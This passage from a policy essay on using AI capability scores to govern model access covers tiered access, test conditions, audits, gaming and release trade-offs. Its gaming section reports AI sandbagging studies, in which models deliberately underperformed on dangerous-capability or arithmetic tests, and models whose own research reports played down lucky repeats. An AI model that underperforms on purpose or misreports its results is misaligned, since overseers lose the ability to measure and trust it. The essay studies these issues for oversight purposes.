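In principle, this calculation is the best of the approaches because it includes the attackers and safeguards that a capability score leaves out. But its inputs are mostly guesses. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative, and they start from an estimate that worldwide cybercrime losses are between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. For biology, they found too little evidence to propose a limit at all. For now, the calculation is more useful for finding which assumption a decision depends on than for making the decision.

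### What safeguards and applicants change

Evidence about safeguards can change the score that applies to a particular user, but not the model's own score of 0.95 for cyberattacks. Suppose skilled testers attack the finished product and never get hacking help that scores above 0.25. The product then passes on all four dangers, though the model without safeguards still fails.

| Situation | Hacking score that applies | Decision |
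|---|---|---|
| Public product, weak safeguards | 0.80 | Restrict |
| Public product, strong safeguards | 0.25 | Release on the developer's servers |
| Power company wants to search its own software for flaws | 0.95 | Allow that use, with identity checks and logging |
| Developer wants to publish the weights | 0.95 | Do not publish |

The power company gets access even though the score that applies to it is far above the limit, because its identity and purpose are separate evidence. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and the checks approve 5% of malicious applicants and 90% of honest ones. About one approved applicant in 18,000 would then be malicious, so a group of 200 approved organisations would have roughly a 1% chance of including one. Stolen accounts and disloyal employees would add to this risk, so vetted users still need monitoring.

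Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, turn these ideas into a rule for regulators. They rate a system on capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and a combination of its purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest tier on any of the four decides:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

Anyone may use Tier 1 systems, which are for learning. Tier 2 is for research and development and involves registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations can use Tier 3, which is for frontier systems. The example model would probably be in Tier 3 because of its hacking ability.

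Toh and Jain rate capability first by training compute, then by benchmarks, and finally by tests of dangerous skills. Each step costs more and is more accurate than the one before. A developer cannot lower a system's tier by declaring a harmless purpose. Good evidence on safeguards widens access within a tier, while a system without such evidence gets the narrowest access or moves provisionally to a higher tier.

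The rule about purpose closes an obvious loophole, but the rule about fields seems too strict. Any system for operational use in fields such as aviation or finance belongs in Tier 3, so a simple program that helps a bank sort invoices might need the same controls as a frontier model. Strict limits on Tier 3 could also have kept Fable 5 from the public despite its safeguards. The tiered model is a proposal that nobody has tested in use.

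### Conditions for the test

None of these rules can make up for a bad score. Measurement specialists, safety engineers and policy researchers have proposed conditions for using scores, and each condition has a drawback.

The purpose of a capability score should be stated, because a score that is good enough for choosing which models to examine may be too weak for banning one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that developers' thresholds often leave unclear whether the attacker is a beginner or an expert, so tests without experts can underestimate the danger. Stating the purpose means paying for separate tests for separate uses. Since a narrow purpose could leave officials unprepared for a danger nobody listed, they can allow an emergency review, as long as it does not treat the old score as evidence about the new danger.

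The purpose should include what each result will lead to. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the EU's Code of Practice as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The code makes developers define their risk tiers beforehand. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this critical because it stops developers from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release.

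A low score means little unless testers tried roughly as hard as a capable attacker would to draw out what the model can do. This takes weeks of expert work and often deep access to the model. Ziosi and colleagues cite research in which tests limited to a model's outputs underestimated risk. Testers can always try harder, so a developer can never prove that its testers tried hard enough. A practical standard is to match the budget of the attackers who matter most.

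**Reported uncertainty.** *Measurement Without Validity* finds that 26 of the 55 papers it examines on AI agents do not report how far graders agree beyond chance. It proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect, for scores that decide whether a system can be released. Graders can agree and still be wrong. On one set of airline tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time, and an automatic grader would repeat that mistake every time. Repeated runs and extra graders cost money, and a wide range of possible scores lets each side quote the end it prefers. Officials can prevent that by deciding in advance to use the upper end of the range when a score measures danger.

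**A margin below the threshold.** The Code of Practice calls for a margin to cover weak elicitation, later model improvements and safeguard failures. In the example, officials might allow 0.05 for measurement error, 0.10 for weak elicitation and 0.10 for later improvements. They would then restrict models scoring above 0.35 instead of 0.60. The example model's autonomy score is exactly 0.35.

This margin would hold back some harmless models, and developers could fairly call the numbers arbitrary. But having no margin means assuming that all three allowances are zero, which is less plausible. Publishing each allowance separately would also reward better testing, because a developer that proved its elicitation was strong could ask for a smaller margin.

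### Conditions for the people and records around it

**Capability should be measured by someone without a stake in the result.** Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes asking who wrote a threshold, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. The paper is about definitions of artificial general intelligence, and nobody else has tested its method, but its questions also suit access decisions. Ziosi and colleagues describe audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor and could sometimes block bad results.

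Independent testing is expensive and gives more people access to a dangerous model. Developers also know their models best, so outsiders working alone may get lower scores and miss dangers. The developer's staff could therefore help draw out the model's full capabilities, while outsiders choose the tests, watch the runs and publish the results. Pooling funds and rotating auditors would make the auditors less dependent on any one company.

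**Expiry date**

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a benchmark as something that wears out. As models improve, fewer people can write questions hard enough to test them, so replacement benchmarks cost more. A private test-maker gets only part of the benefit of a good test, so it will tend to invest too little, which is an argument for public funding.

An expired score could trigger a retest while access continues, since developers could object to an expiry date that cuts off products that have caused no trouble. A score should also expire early if new tools or training methods make the model much more capable. These rules don't help with published weights, because a worse result on a retest would come too late to restrict access.

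Developers should be able to contest a restriction, because tests can be wrong and a developer may have evidence that officials lack. This is one reason the EU's AI Act includes a right of rebuttal. Appeals take time, and rich companies can use them to wear down a small agency, but keeping the restriction in place during the appeal removes much of the incentive to delay. Outside researchers should also be able to contest a clearance, because the developer of a dangerous model that passed has no reason to object.

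Without a record of later outcomes, nobody will learn whether the scores predict anything. Ziosi and colleagues note that IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, already stresses comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones. Keeping records costs developers money and can intrude on users' privacy. Restrictions also distort the record, though developers can still check their forecasts of attempted misuse against it.

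### Gaming

When a score controls access, developers have a reason to influence it. They want high scores on tests of safety and general ability, but they may want low scores on tests of dangerous skills.

**Training to the test.** Esposito and Zhang cite documented cases in which benchmark questions were in the training data of models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. For access decisions, the bigger worry is a model that learns to refuse the requests in a safety test but still answers similar ones. Emmerson and colleagues therefore base their final scores only on altered versions of the published questions. A person checked a sample of these and found that 83% still tested the same harm, so some changes in score may reflect a change in what the question tests. New questions kept secret are better but cost more.

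A developer that chooses which safety results to report can make a dangerous model look safe, even without intending to deceive. If the model has a 30% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has a 76% chance of passing at least one, and the developer can publish only that one. In Epoch AI's research experiment, the models' own reports left out or played down the lucky repeats behind their results. The remedy is to register the tests before running them and publish every result, including failed and repeated runs.

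Developers can avoid a restriction by keeping a system's score just under the threshold. The best-documented case is Nvidia's H20 chip, which scored just below an export limit. This was legal, and predictable rules are partly meant to let people plan this way. It becomes a problem when a system just below the line is nearly as dangerous as one above it. Regulators can look for an unusual cluster of systems below the line, but there are too few frontier models for this to be reliable. They would do better to examine a random sample of the systems below the line and keep the power to restrict a system on other evidence.

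**Systems that perform below their ability.** In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could, when told to, do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge and still score normally on harmless tests. A dishonest developer could therefore hide what a model can do, but the study did not show that models would hide an ability unprompted. Later that year, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that some models did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of that ability. These were contrived tests of models that are now old, and they do not show how often this happens in real evaluations.

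Testers can partly guard against a model hiding its ability. Scores on different abilities usually rise together, so testers should look more closely at a model that is excellent at programming but unexpectedly poor at hacking. They can also train the model further on the skill, as OpenAI did before it published the gpt-oss weights, and read the full record of what the model did. A model that consistently concealed its ability might still go undetected, so a low score from a model that could plausibly recognise the test should count for less than the same score from a weaker model.

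### Whether a score may loosen restrictions

A capability score can justify loosening a restriction as well as tightening one. If strong testing shows that a restricted model lacks a skill that the harm requires, the reason for the restriction is gone. Letting scores tighten restrictions but never loosen them would protect against gaming, since a developer would gain nothing from a falsely low score. But it would also make false alarms permanent and give developers little reason to pay for better tests.

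Loosening limits on access should require better evidence than tightening them, because the developer usually wants looser limits and a mistake exposes the public to harm. A low score should count in favor of loosening only if the test meets the conditions above, and only for the danger it measures. In the example, a score of 0.20 for persuasion could justify lifting limits on political writing, but not on hacking.

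A competitor's model with the same abilities is a weaker reason to loosen the rules. *Toward Risk Thresholds* warns that always comparing new models with existing ones can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

### Withheld benefits and releases that nobody can undo

Wrongly restricting access to a model causes harm. When developers keep weights private, people lose privacy and independent research. Toh and Jain also list adaptation to neglected languages and less dependence on a few companies among the benefits lost. If developers restrict the hosted model as well, the restriction can delay medical research or leave software flaws unrepaired. Some of these losses are irreversible, since a later release can't help a patient who died waiting for a treatment.

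A mistaken delay stops causing new losses when access begins, but a dangerous model with published weights can keep causing harm for as long as people have copies. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200.

Suppose a release is worth $100 million a month, and three more months of testing would reliably show whether the model is dangerous, so waiting costs $300 million. If the model is dangerous, publishing its weights would cause $100 billion of harm, while hosting it would cause $20 billion before the developer switched it off.

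| Chance that the model is dangerous | Cost of waiting | Expected harm if hosted | Expected harm if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $300 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| 1% | $300 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| 3% | $300 million | $600 million | $3 billion |

In this example, the break-even chance is 0.3% for publishing the weights and 1.5% for hosting the model, so justifying publication takes evidence that the chance is five times lower. At 0.1%, the developer should go ahead with either kind of release. At 1%, it should host the model now but wait before publishing the weights. At 3%, it should wait before doing either.

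The calculation treats every dollar of harm alike and assumes that the extra tests work. If the tests could never settle the question, waiting three months would only postpone the same decision. An agency that delays a release should therefore be able to name the evidence it is waiting for and the result that would change its mind.
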